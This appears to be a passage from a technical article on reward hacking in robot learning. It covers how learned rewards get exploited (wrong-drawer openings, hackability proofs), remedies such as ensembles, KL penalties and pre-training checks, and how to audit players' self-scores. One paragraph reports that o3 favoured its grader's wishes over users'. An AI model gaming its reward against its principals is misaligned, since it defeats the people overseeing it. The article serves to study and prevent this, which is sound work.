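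In this experiment, Robometer scored opening the wrong drawer only slightly below opening the right one. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, while all other failures averaged about 0.18. Training makes an outcome more common when it scores above the average of the attempts it can replace, which here was 0.32. Both kinds of drawer opening scored well above that average, so training would make both more common.

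The mathematics is simple if training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The best policy then gives each behaviour a new probability

π(behaviour) ∝ π₀(behaviour) × exp(r / β)

where π₀ is the starting policy, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. For a rough check, treat every attempt as earning the average score for its outcome. With β = 0.5, the formula turns 17% success and 14% wrong-drawer failures into 30% and 23%, which is close to what happened.

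Robometer had also passed the usual accuracy test, scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. This overall figure was high because only 72 of the 424 failures were wrong-drawer attempts. Robometer scored the success higher 54% of the time against those, barely better than chance, and 91% of the time against the other failures.

With a different starting policy and drawer layout, Robometer did give higher scores to attempts on the wrong drawer. Of the 16 highest-scoring attempts out of roughly 21,000, 13 were failures involving the wrong drawer. In a restricted version of the experiment, one training method led the robot to concentrate on the highest-scoring behaviour, and its success rate fell.

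A cup game could easily produce the same weakness. If players only pick up the right cup, the reward model's training data will contain no low scores for putting someone else's cup on the shelf. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples of the right action on the wrong object. Players could supply these by deliberately handling the wrong cup in a few rounds and giving those actions low scores.

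These robots could behave this way without any concept of being scored. However, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) found that later training stages of OpenAI's language model o3 sided more with what they believed their grader wanted when it conflicted with what users or developers wanted.

### Why a nearly right reward can still mislead

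Skalse and colleagues give reward hacking a formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect under one reward function, and J₂(π) the total under another. The two functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A robot could switch from policy π′ to policy π and earn more of the learned reward, J₂, but less of the true reward, J₁.

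They prove that this is almost impossible to avoid when policies can include some randomness. Two reward functions are then unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order, or if one of them gives every policy the same value. Getting the order of individual outcomes right isn't enough, as a small example shows:

| | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always places the cup gently | 10 | 10 |
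| Always drops it onto the shelf | 5 | 6 |
| Always misses the shelf | 0 | 0 |
| Places it gently 55% of the time, misses 45% | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The learned reward ranks the first three rows correctly and has only one wrong value, which is off by 1 point. Yet it gives a higher average score to a robot that always drops the cup than to one that places it gently 55% of the time, while the true reward ranks them the other way round. A reward model fitted to human scores will always contain errors of this size, so nearly every learned reward is hackable.

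A hackable reward does not guarantee hacking, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. In the example, placing the cup gently every time scores highest under both rewards, and a robot that trains for long enough may learn to do this. The definition counts any disagreement between the two rewards, even over behavior that the robot never reaches in training. They acknowledge that this may be too strict, and recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a safe setting and then validating the policy before deployment.

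*Correlated Proxies* (2024) is concerned with a narrower problem, a reward that tracks the true one at first but leaves the robot worse off than before when it trains on it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes the condition as

J(policy trained on the learned reward) < J(starting policy)

where J measures the true reward. Whether the drawer robot meets this condition depends on how bad it is to open the wrong drawer. If that costs nothing, the robot improved. If it costs as much as a success earns, the 10.9-point rise in wrong-drawer failures slightly outweighs the 10.2-point rise in successes, and the robot would have done as well without the training.

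### Scoring the robot's own attempts

The most direct remedy is to keep collecting scores while the robot trains. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. When they kept collecting comparisons, annotators could mark down behavior that exploited a loophole once it appeared often enough in the clips. Performance still sometimes fell while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors.

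The full schedule used 6,800 comparisons per game. At 3 to 5 seconds each, that takes a person six to nine hours, and robots also need time to produce the clips. New feedback can also introduce new mistakes. Some annotators tried to encourage the agent to explore in a particular direction, but instead gave so much reward to certain situations that it got stuck in them, repeating the same behavior.

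Fresh comparisons did not solve the problem for the simulated robots that Tien and colleagues studied. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten attempts from the latest policy, had the program compare them with one another and with the stored recordings, and updated both the reward model and the policy. The robots still performed badly, even though the reward model did very well on test pairs throughout. Tien and colleagues describe this test as preliminary, and it differs from the Atari work in too many ways to tell why fresh comparisons didn't help here.

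Engineers can try to choose the most useful attempts to ask about. *UBP2* (2026) trains several reward models and asks for comparisons of clips with a high predicted reward on which the models disagree. Those clips are the most likely to contain a loophole. Ibarz and colleagues, however, found that choosing clips by disagreement between models worked no better than choosing them at random and slowed training.

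Fresh scores are also no longer self-scores, so they leave out what only the person steering knows. To keep self-scoring, some rounds of the game could start from positions where the robot went wrong, such as with the cup already pressed against the camera. Players would steer out of those positions and score their own actions, which would fill some of the gaps in the data. No one appears to have tested this.

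### Lowering the reward where the model is unsure

Another option is to train an ensemble of several reward models on the same scores, starting each from different random settings. The models should agree on familiar situations, where the scores constrain them, and disagree elsewhere. The software can then subtract a penalty for disagreement from the predicted reward, such as one standard deviation of the models' predictions.

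| | Five models' estimates | Average | Average minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle placement | 7, 8, 7, 8, 7 | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| Cup held in front of the shelf | 10, 10, 10, 9, 1 | 8.0 | 4.5 |

The robot would hold the cup in front of the shelf if it maximized only the average, but with the penalty it places the cup. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues generally for this kind of caution in training language models.

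Training and running an ensemble of five models takes about five times as much compute as using one. The penalty for disagreement between the models also discourages good behaviour that is new, which is a drawback if the robot is supposed to outperform its players. The penalty fails when all the models make the same mistake, as they would if the jar were hidden from the camera, because it is then close to zero. Ensembles therefore help much more with gaps in the data than with players' biases.

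*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers the reward where human annotations vary. This is hard to do with self-scores because only one player scores each attempt. The method would need clips that several players had scored.

A stricter version gives no reward when the model is unsure. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the robot's progress by matching its last few video frames to a single successful demonstration. The robot gets 1 point only if the match is good enough and it is further along than at any earlier moment in that attempt, so it can't collect reward by hovering at the same stage.

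In one comparison, a failed attempt at folding cloth earned half as much reward as a successful one with the confidence requirement, but almost twice as much without it. After 30 practice attempts on real robots, the method succeeded in 17 of 30 trials at picking up an eraser and 14 of 30 at passing an object between two arms, compared with 9 and 5 for a plain success-or-failure reward. Setting the requirement too high made learning worse, because the robot lost reward for real progress. The method also uses no scores, so it can't distinguish a gentle landing from a hard one unless they look different from the demonstration.

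### Staying close to what players did

If the reward model is reliable only near the players' recordings, engineers can keep the robot there. A common method is to train it to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy π has moved from the starting policy π₀, which might be a copy of the players' behaviour. This is the penalty in the drawer calculation. Doubling β from 0.5 to 1 lowers the predicted share of wrong-drawer failures from 23% to 18%, but it also lowers success from 30% to 23%. The penalty holds back good and bad changes alike.

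In the experiments, wrong-drawer failures increased with distance from the starting policy at every checkpoint, so gentler training only delayed them. Policies trained on rewards without this flaw moved about as far from it, so distance is a poor warning sign. If the players are clumsy, a strong penalty on this distance also keeps the robot clumsy.

Tien and colleagues also tried a penalty, training a separate network to recognise behaviour unlike the recordings and subtracting its estimate from the reward. The robot did even worse, apparently because it had found errors in that network as well. They suspect a different form of penalty could work.

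### Stopping early

During reward hacking, true performance often rises for a while and then falls as the learned reward keeps climbing. Stopping training when true performance peaks would avoid the worst of the hacking. Neither the learned reward nor its accuracy on stored recordings shows when that happens, so someone has to measure success independently throughout training.

Detecting a 10-point drop from a 30% success rate with reasonable confidence takes around 200 trials per checkpoint. On a real robot, testing each checkpoint takes an hour and 40 minutes if a cup attempt takes 18 seconds and the reset takes 12.

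The drawer robot's training had no clear best stopping point, because successes and wrong-drawer failures both increased from the first checkpoint that the team evaluated. Stopping early would have reduced both. Counting each kind of failure separately would at least have revealed this tradeoff.

### Testing the reward before training

Researchers can catch a bad reward before the robot trains on it. Luo and colleagues propose running the starting policy, labelling each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scoring every attempt with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score above the average of the attempts they could replace, training will probably make them more common. The prediction held in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the nine predictions before training. The check took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one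 training run, and a person can label the attempts from video.

For the cup robot, suppose the reward model gives clean placements an average score of 8, attempts that tip the jar an average of 6, and all attempts together an average of 4. The model ranks the outcomes correctly, but the check still predicts that training will produce more tipped jars, because their average is above the overall average. The check can only test failures that someone has thought to label and that the starting policy already produces, so it would miss a trick like the fake grasp if it first appeared during training.

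When the check finds a problem, the reward has to change. Luo and colleagues repaired theirs in simulation. After each attempt, the software returned every object the instruction didn't mention to its starting position, re-rendered the video frames and gave them to Robometer, so opening the wrong drawer earned no extra reward. Success rose to 31%, as high as with the simulator's own measure, and wrong-drawer failures stayed at about 16%. The same repair would be a mistake in the cup task. The instruction there mentions only the cup and the shelf, so the software would stand the jar upright again before the reward model received the frames.

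## Checking and correcting the scores

Testing a reward model on labelled attempts reveals its faults only if the labels are right, so engineers also need to check the scores themselves. For the cup game, a full check would go in this order:

1. Train the players before their scores count.
2. Have everyone score the same reference clips.
3. Show each player some clips twice without telling them.
4. Have a second person score a random sample.
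5. Calculate how well the two sets of scores agree.
6. Correct the scores, or drop the ones that nobody can correct.
7. Train the robot and measure its success independently.

No published study appears to have tried all seven steps on players' scores of their own actions, though researchers have tested several of the steps separately.

### Training the players

*Training People to Reward Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that people can learn to give better scores. In the study, 20 novices saw a dot for the position of a robot's gripper and an arrow for its next movement, and used a slider to set the reward for that movement. Software chose the eight pairs of position and movement in each test, so the novices were not scoring their own actions.

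The robot had to learn to reach a point and, as a separate skill, to reach a line. For the point, the correct reward was

reward = −0.01 × (distance from the target² + length of the movement²)

with both lengths in millimetres. A 20 mm movement that starts 30 mm from the target earns −13, whichever way it goes. The robot still learns to move towards the target, because it plans ahead and later rewards are higher there. A novice who marks down a movement for going the wrong way is making a sensible judgement, but not the one this learning algorithm needs.

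All 20 people took both tests, practised on the point skill and took both tests again. The practice exercises first changed one thing at a time, such as the distance or direction of the movement, and then used random examples. During practice, half of the people also saw a bar showing the correct reward. The table gives the changes for these ten.

| | Point (practised) | Line (new) |
|---|---|---|
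| Error in the scores | −83% (p = 9.78 × 10⁻¹⁴) | −64% (p = 4.73 × 10⁻⁹) |
| Error in the robot's path | −89% (p = 0.013) | −70% (p = 0.27) |
| Robot's total penalty under the true reward | −98% (p = 0.006) | −91% (p = 0.16) |

The ten people without guidance did not change significantly on any measure.

The abstract says guidance caused the 70% improvement on the new skill. But if guidance had no effect, chance would still produce a change at least that large about 27% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that people gave better scores on a new skill, but not that the robot learned it better. Sun and colleagues suggest that several policies earn the same reward on the line task, which makes the robot measures less sensitive. That could explain the result for the path, but it is less convincing for the total penalty, since policies that earn the same reward should have the same total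 penalty. With only ten people, the test could also have missed a real benefit.

The very small p-values for the scores are suspicious too. The test compares each person's scores before and after, and with ten people it can't give a p-value below about 0.002. The analysis probably pooled all 80 scores, treating eight scores from one person as if they came from eight people. An 83% reduction is still large, but the evidence for it is weaker than the p-values suggest.

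Another ten people learned to show the robot the right movement instead of scoring movements. For short runs, up to about 2.8 seconds on the point skill and 0.7 seconds on the line, the robot followed the correct path more closely after copying these people than after learning from the trained scorers. For longer runs, it did better with the trained scorers.

The guidance bar requires a known correct reward, which the cup game doesn't have, so the designers can train players only on clips whose scores the designers have agreed among themselves. This pulls players towards the designers' idea of a good placement, which is a drawback if the aim is to learn what players want.

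Players can also practise steering. In *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (Zhu, Sun and Howard, 2024), similar guidance made novices' demonstrations about 79% more effective on the practised skill and 64% more effective on new ones, measured by how accurately the robot learned. The ten operators for *IMBench* (2026), a robot manipulation benchmark, completed 50 to 60 practice episodes on each task before contributing data. Few players of a game would put up with that much practice, but a tutorial of five or ten tries would at least keep the scores from their clumsiest attempts out of the data.

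### Feedback after each episode

Narayanan and colleagues built a system that coaches operators while they collect data. Every 2.5 seconds during an episode, a vision-language model (one that answers questions about images) estimates which step of the task the operator has reached. Other software measures jerky motion, stalls, rapid opening and closing of the gripper, and commands close to the robot's limits. After the episode, a language model generates feedback for the operator on what went wrong, when it happened and what to change.

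On 100 recorded episodes of a humanoid robot putting an object in a box, the system caught 24 of the 28 failures that an expert had identified and wrongly flagged 2 of the 72 successes. It missed failures when something partly blocked the view or the fault was small. Feedback arrived about 43 seconds after an episode, or 20 seconds if the analysis began while the operator was still working. The system saves labour but is slower than an expert, who needed 15 seconds to review an episode.

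Three novices then tried the system on a task that involved passing an object from one robot arm to the other. The operator who received feedback succeeded in 87% of episodes, and the two without it succeeded in 67% and 53%. With so few people, differences in natural skill could explain the gap. The measure is also circular, because an episode counted as a success if it had three errors or fewer, and the system appears to have counted the errors. An operator could learn to get a lower error count from the system without getting better at the task.

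In a scoring game, players should give their own score before they see any feedback. Otherwise many would copy the feedback, and their scores would add no new information.

### Shared clips and hidden repeats

Reference clips need a written scale. *RoboReward* uses five grades: 1 for no useful change, 2 for a small change towards the goal, 3 for good progress that breaks major requirements, 4 for a result that misses one minor requirement, and 5 for a result that meets them all. In the cup game, designers would have to decide whether a tipped jar breaks a major or a minor requirement, and tell the players. They would also need a rule for turning the middle grades into rewards. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026), a dataset of robot attempts, gives no reward to the 106 attempts that operators graded as suboptimal. This rule is simple, but it would treat a cup that was set down too hard the same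 as one thrown on the floor.

Some reference clips should show the agreed score to teach players the scale. Others should hide it so that engineers can measure how generously each player scores and separate that from how the player moves.

Hidden repeats measure how consistently a player scores. Suppose a player scores 20 clips in the first week and the same 20 in the third, and the differences between each clip's two scores have a standard deviation of 2.8. Both scores contain random error, so the error in a single score is 2.8/√2, or about 2 points. The average difference shows whether the player's standards have shifted. If the later scores are 0.8 higher on average, the standard error of that average is 2.8/√20, or about 0.6, so the shift could easily be due to chance. Engineers would need more repeats, or the same shift in several players, before correcting for it.

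### Measuring agreement with a second scorer

Players who score consistently can still make the same mistake every time, so someone else has to score some of the same episodes. The second scorer should work from the recording without seeing the player's score or points. Engineers should choose the episodes at random, because choosing suspicious-looking ones will inflate the estimated error rate.

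Careful people make few mistakes when the outcome is clear. In Cowling (2026), *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, an operator noted whether a robot had put a green ball in a basket within 30 seconds. The operator's scores did not match the recordings in 27 of 1,340 episodes (2%). However, the operator was scoring a robot rather than their own actions, and had no points to win.

The percentage of matching answers can be a misleading measure of agreement. If two people each mark 95 of 100 attempts as successes, they will agree on most of them even if they press the buttons at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

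κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The feedback system and the expert agreed on 94 of 100 episodes. Given how often each reported failure, chance would produce about 61% agreement, so kappa is 0.85. Suppose instead that two people each mark five failures in 100 attempts, but only one of those failures is the same. Their scores match on 92 attempts, almost as many, but chance agreement is 90.5% and kappa is only 0.16.

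When a player and a second scorer grade the same clips on a scale with several grades, weighted kappa measures their agreement, counting large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

| Player's grade | Second scorer: bad | Second scorer: fair | Second scorer: good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Fair | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Good | 2 | 8 | 15 |

Weighted kappa usually weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two grades. The 17 clips whose grades differ by one count 1 each, and the 2 whose grades differ by two count 4 each, for a total of 25. If both people assigned grades at random, but used each grade as often as they did here, the expected total would be 64.6. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 25/64.6, or 0.61, compared with 0.42 for ordinary kappa.

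Neither figure shows whether the player's scores tend to be too high or too low. The player gave the higher grade on 14 clips and the lower one on 5, which suggests the player scores generously. Engineers should always report this split alongside kappa, because random error and bias need different corrections.

For scores from 0 to 10, the intraclass correlation is more convenient. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the clips:

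ICC = variance between clips / (variance between clips + variance between scorers + random variance)

Suppose a player scores three clips 5, 7 and 9, and a second person scores them 2, 4 and 6. The ordinary correlation is 1 because both people rank and space the clips identically. But the variance between clips is 4 and the variance between scorers is 4.5, so the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 4/8.5, or 0.47. A version of the ICC that leaves out the variance between scorers gives 1. That version suits a loss function that compares each player's clips only with that player's other clips. The lower figure is relevant if engineers pool the raw scores of many players.

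Both statistics fall when the clips are nearly all alike, even if the scorers are careful, so the sample should include failures as well as good placements. Two scorers can also agree and both be wrong, for example when the jar is hidden from the camera.

### Vision-language models as second scorers

A vision-language model could score every episode instead of a sample. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. It used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a model recognises, so guessing gives 50%. The best model reached 77%. On assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether two parts are touching, no model exceeded 60%.

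The models also tended to label attempts as successes when the evidence was unclear. Navasardyan and colleagues read one model's explanations and found that it tended to default to success unless there was proof of failure. In one recording, a robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but the model's explanation described the apple as clearly visible inside. This bias is especially unhelpful for checking self-scores, because players may also overrate their borderline attempts.

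Obvious remedies improved accuracy only slightly. A majority vote of the three best models scored 78%, compared with 76% for the best model alone. Cropping the video to the region where the outcome is decided raised the best model's accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. It corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong.

Newer models do much better in some settings. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Their balanced accuracy was 92% to 93% on attempts by one type of low-cost robot arm, but 74% to 79% on attempts from a range of other labs and robots. Chen's own model, trained on about 52,600 robot episodes, scored 95% and 78% on the same two sets of attempts. All four models were right about 93% to 94% of the time on 135 clips from public datasets, but this excludes another 65 clips whose outcome the person labelling them could not determine.

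The three general models received only four frames of each attempt. In the 18-second cup episode, those frames would be six seconds apart. A model might detect the jar lying on its side in the last frame, but it would almost certainly miss a hard landing. Chen's model received ten frames, which would still be two seconds apart.

Engineers can run a version of the hidden-repeat test on models by rewording the task. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had models score the same recording under several descriptions of the same goal. With the most heavily reworded descriptions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated 16% of recordings as a success under one wording and a failure under another, and GPT-5.1 did so for 30%. Two smaller models trained specifically to score robots did so for 9% and 11%.

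*RoboReward* shows how much an automated scorer's errors can harm training when the scorer supplies the reward. The team trained a real robot arm separately with three sources of reward and tested each trained policy 20 times.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| *RoboReward* model | 50% | 80% |
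| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

With so few trials, the gaps between the person and the *RoboReward* model could be due to chance, but the gaps between the person and Gemini are too large for that. Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison with the newer models that Chen tested. For now, these models are best used to choose which episodes a person should look at.

### An audit of 200 episodes

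Suppose players mark 160 of 200 cup episodes (80%) as successes. A checker watches 40 of those 160, chosen at random, and finds that 6 failed. The checker also watches 20 of the 40 episodes marked as failures and finds 1 success.

| Player's mark | Episodes | Checked | Wrong | Estimated true successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 160 | 40 | 6 (15%) | 160 × 0.85 = 136 |
| Failure | 40 | 20 | 1 (5%) | 40 × 0.05 = 2 |
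| Total | 200 | 60 | 7 | 138 (69%) |

Another random sample would give a slightly different answer. The variance of the estimated number of successes is the sum, over the two groups, of

N² × (1 − n/N) × p(1 − p)/(n − 1)

where N is the number of episodes in the group, n is the number checked and p is the share of checked episodes that succeeded. This gives 62.8 for the marked successes and 2.0 for the marked failures. The standard error is √64.8, or about 8 episodes, which is 4 percentage points. The 95% range is therefore roughly 61% to 77%. The formula is only approximate with counts as small as 1 in 20, but the players' figure of 80% is clearly too high.

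Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the marked successes, so any further checks should focus on them. If the checker watched another 40 of them and found the same error rate, the margin would shrink from about 8 points to 5.

A vision-language model could help find the remaining false successes. Suppose it correctly identifies 90% of successes and 60% of failures, for a balanced accuracy of 75%. Among the 160 episodes marked as successes, it would flag about 14 of the 24 real failures and about 14 of the 136 real successes. A person would then review about 28 episodes instead of 160, but about 10 false successes would remain. The random sample is still necessary because the flagged episodes don't show how many failures the model missed.

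### Correcting or dropping scores

The simplest correction uses the audited error rates to set the reward model's training labels. Engineers would give a marked success a probability of 0.85 instead of 1, and a marked failure 0.05 instead of 0. These labels are right on average, but not if players inflate their marks selectively. Engineers should look at the six false successes first and, if they share a fault, such as a cup leaning on the edge of the shelf, relabel every similar episode.

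A small set of careful labels can also correct a large set of less reliable ones. For *VLMs for Videogame Data Annotation*, Schmid and Frosio (2026) had a person label about four and a half minutes of a racing game, which took less than an hour. ChatGPT-5.4 caught 92% of the frames in which the car was hitting a barrier, but 43% of its reports were false. Schmid and Frosio then fitted a weighted sum of the model's answers to three questions, so that evidence that the car was in the middle of the road could count against a reported collision. False reports fell to 28% of the total, but the share of real hits caught also fell, to 80%. A cup game could combine players' answers about the jar, the landing and the path in the same way, using the audited episodes to set the weights.

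Dropping data is riskier when training a reward model than when training a robot to copy demonstrations. *IMBench* keeps only episodes that a reviewer rates 4 or 5 out of 5, which makes sense for demonstrations but would leave a reward model with few examples of bad behaviour. Dropping every episode on which two scorers disagree would also remove the leaning cups and other borderline cases that the model most needs to learn. A player who gave a low score to a clean-looking pass may have felt a near miss that the second scorer couldn't see, so it is worth asking the player before overruling the score.

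Engineers have the clearest reason to drop a player's scores when the ones given to hidden repeats agree no better than chance. They can still keep the recordings for other people to score later.

### Testing the trained robot

Agreement between scorers doesn't show that the robot will learn the task, so the last check is an independent measure of success. Schmid and Frosio (2026) give a small example in *Training a Conditioned Video Game Agent on a VLM Annotated Dataset*. They trained a game-playing program on recordings of human play that a vision-language model had scored, then checked its driving using the game's position and speed data, which they had kept out of training.

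The car was in the middle of the road 43% of the time when instructed to drive there and 37% of the time when instructed to do the opposite, so the scores seem to have had some effect. But a program that copied the players without using any scores stayed in the middle 45% of the time. It also hit the barriers less often, 5% of the time versus 9% for the program instructed to stay in the middle. Engineers should likewise compare a cup robot with a policy that copies the players' episodes. They could also train one robot on the raw scores and another on the corrected ones to find out whether the corrections helped.

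Small tests can't settle such comparisons. When Cowling tested the same policy twice on the same ten placements, the number of successes differed by 2 on average. Even if a cup robot succeeds in 69 of 100 trials, the margin of error is about 9 points either way. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), which compares four policies on a real robot arm, estimates that detecting a 5-point difference in success rates takes 600 to 1,500 paired trials for each type of object. Comparing the full distribution of finishing times took far fewer, and distinguished the policies in two pairs with 30 or fewer trials per object. The paper also recommends switching between policies at random within a session, without telling the operator which one is running. Otherwise, an operator who expects the new policy to do better may give it easier starting positions or judge its borderline attempts more leniently.

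### When to stop training

Engineers should repeat the independent test during training and decide beforehand what result would make them stop. One bad block of ten trials is weak evidence, because repeated tests of the same policy vary so much. If results are still worse in a larger test, or any of the following patterns appears, engineers have good reason to pause and look at the recordings.

| Sign | Likely cause |
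|---|---|
| Predicted reward rises while measured success stalls or falls | The robot is exploiting an error in the reward model |
| Success rises, but so does one kind of failure | The reward model scores that failure above the average attempt |
| Attempts get longer without succeeding more often | Generous scores give the robot reward for every step, so it delays finishing |
| Attempts get shorter and more of them fail | Penalties for each step make a quick failure cheaper than a slow success |
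| The robot approaches the cup, backs away and approaches again | Approaching earns more reward than backing away loses |
| Several reward models disagree more and more about new attempts | The robot has moved beyond the situations that players recorded |
| Scorers watching the video report success, but the shelf shows failure | The camera hides the fault |
| The robot gets faster and bumps more things | The model has mistaken a fast player's generous scores for a preference for speed |
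| Predicted reward and measured success fall together | The robot's training or equipment has a problem, such as a worn gripper or a change in lighting, and the scores may be fine |

Some failures justify stopping the robot after a single case. If it swings the cup towards a person or presses it hard against the camera, engineers should halt it immediately and work out the cause afterwards.
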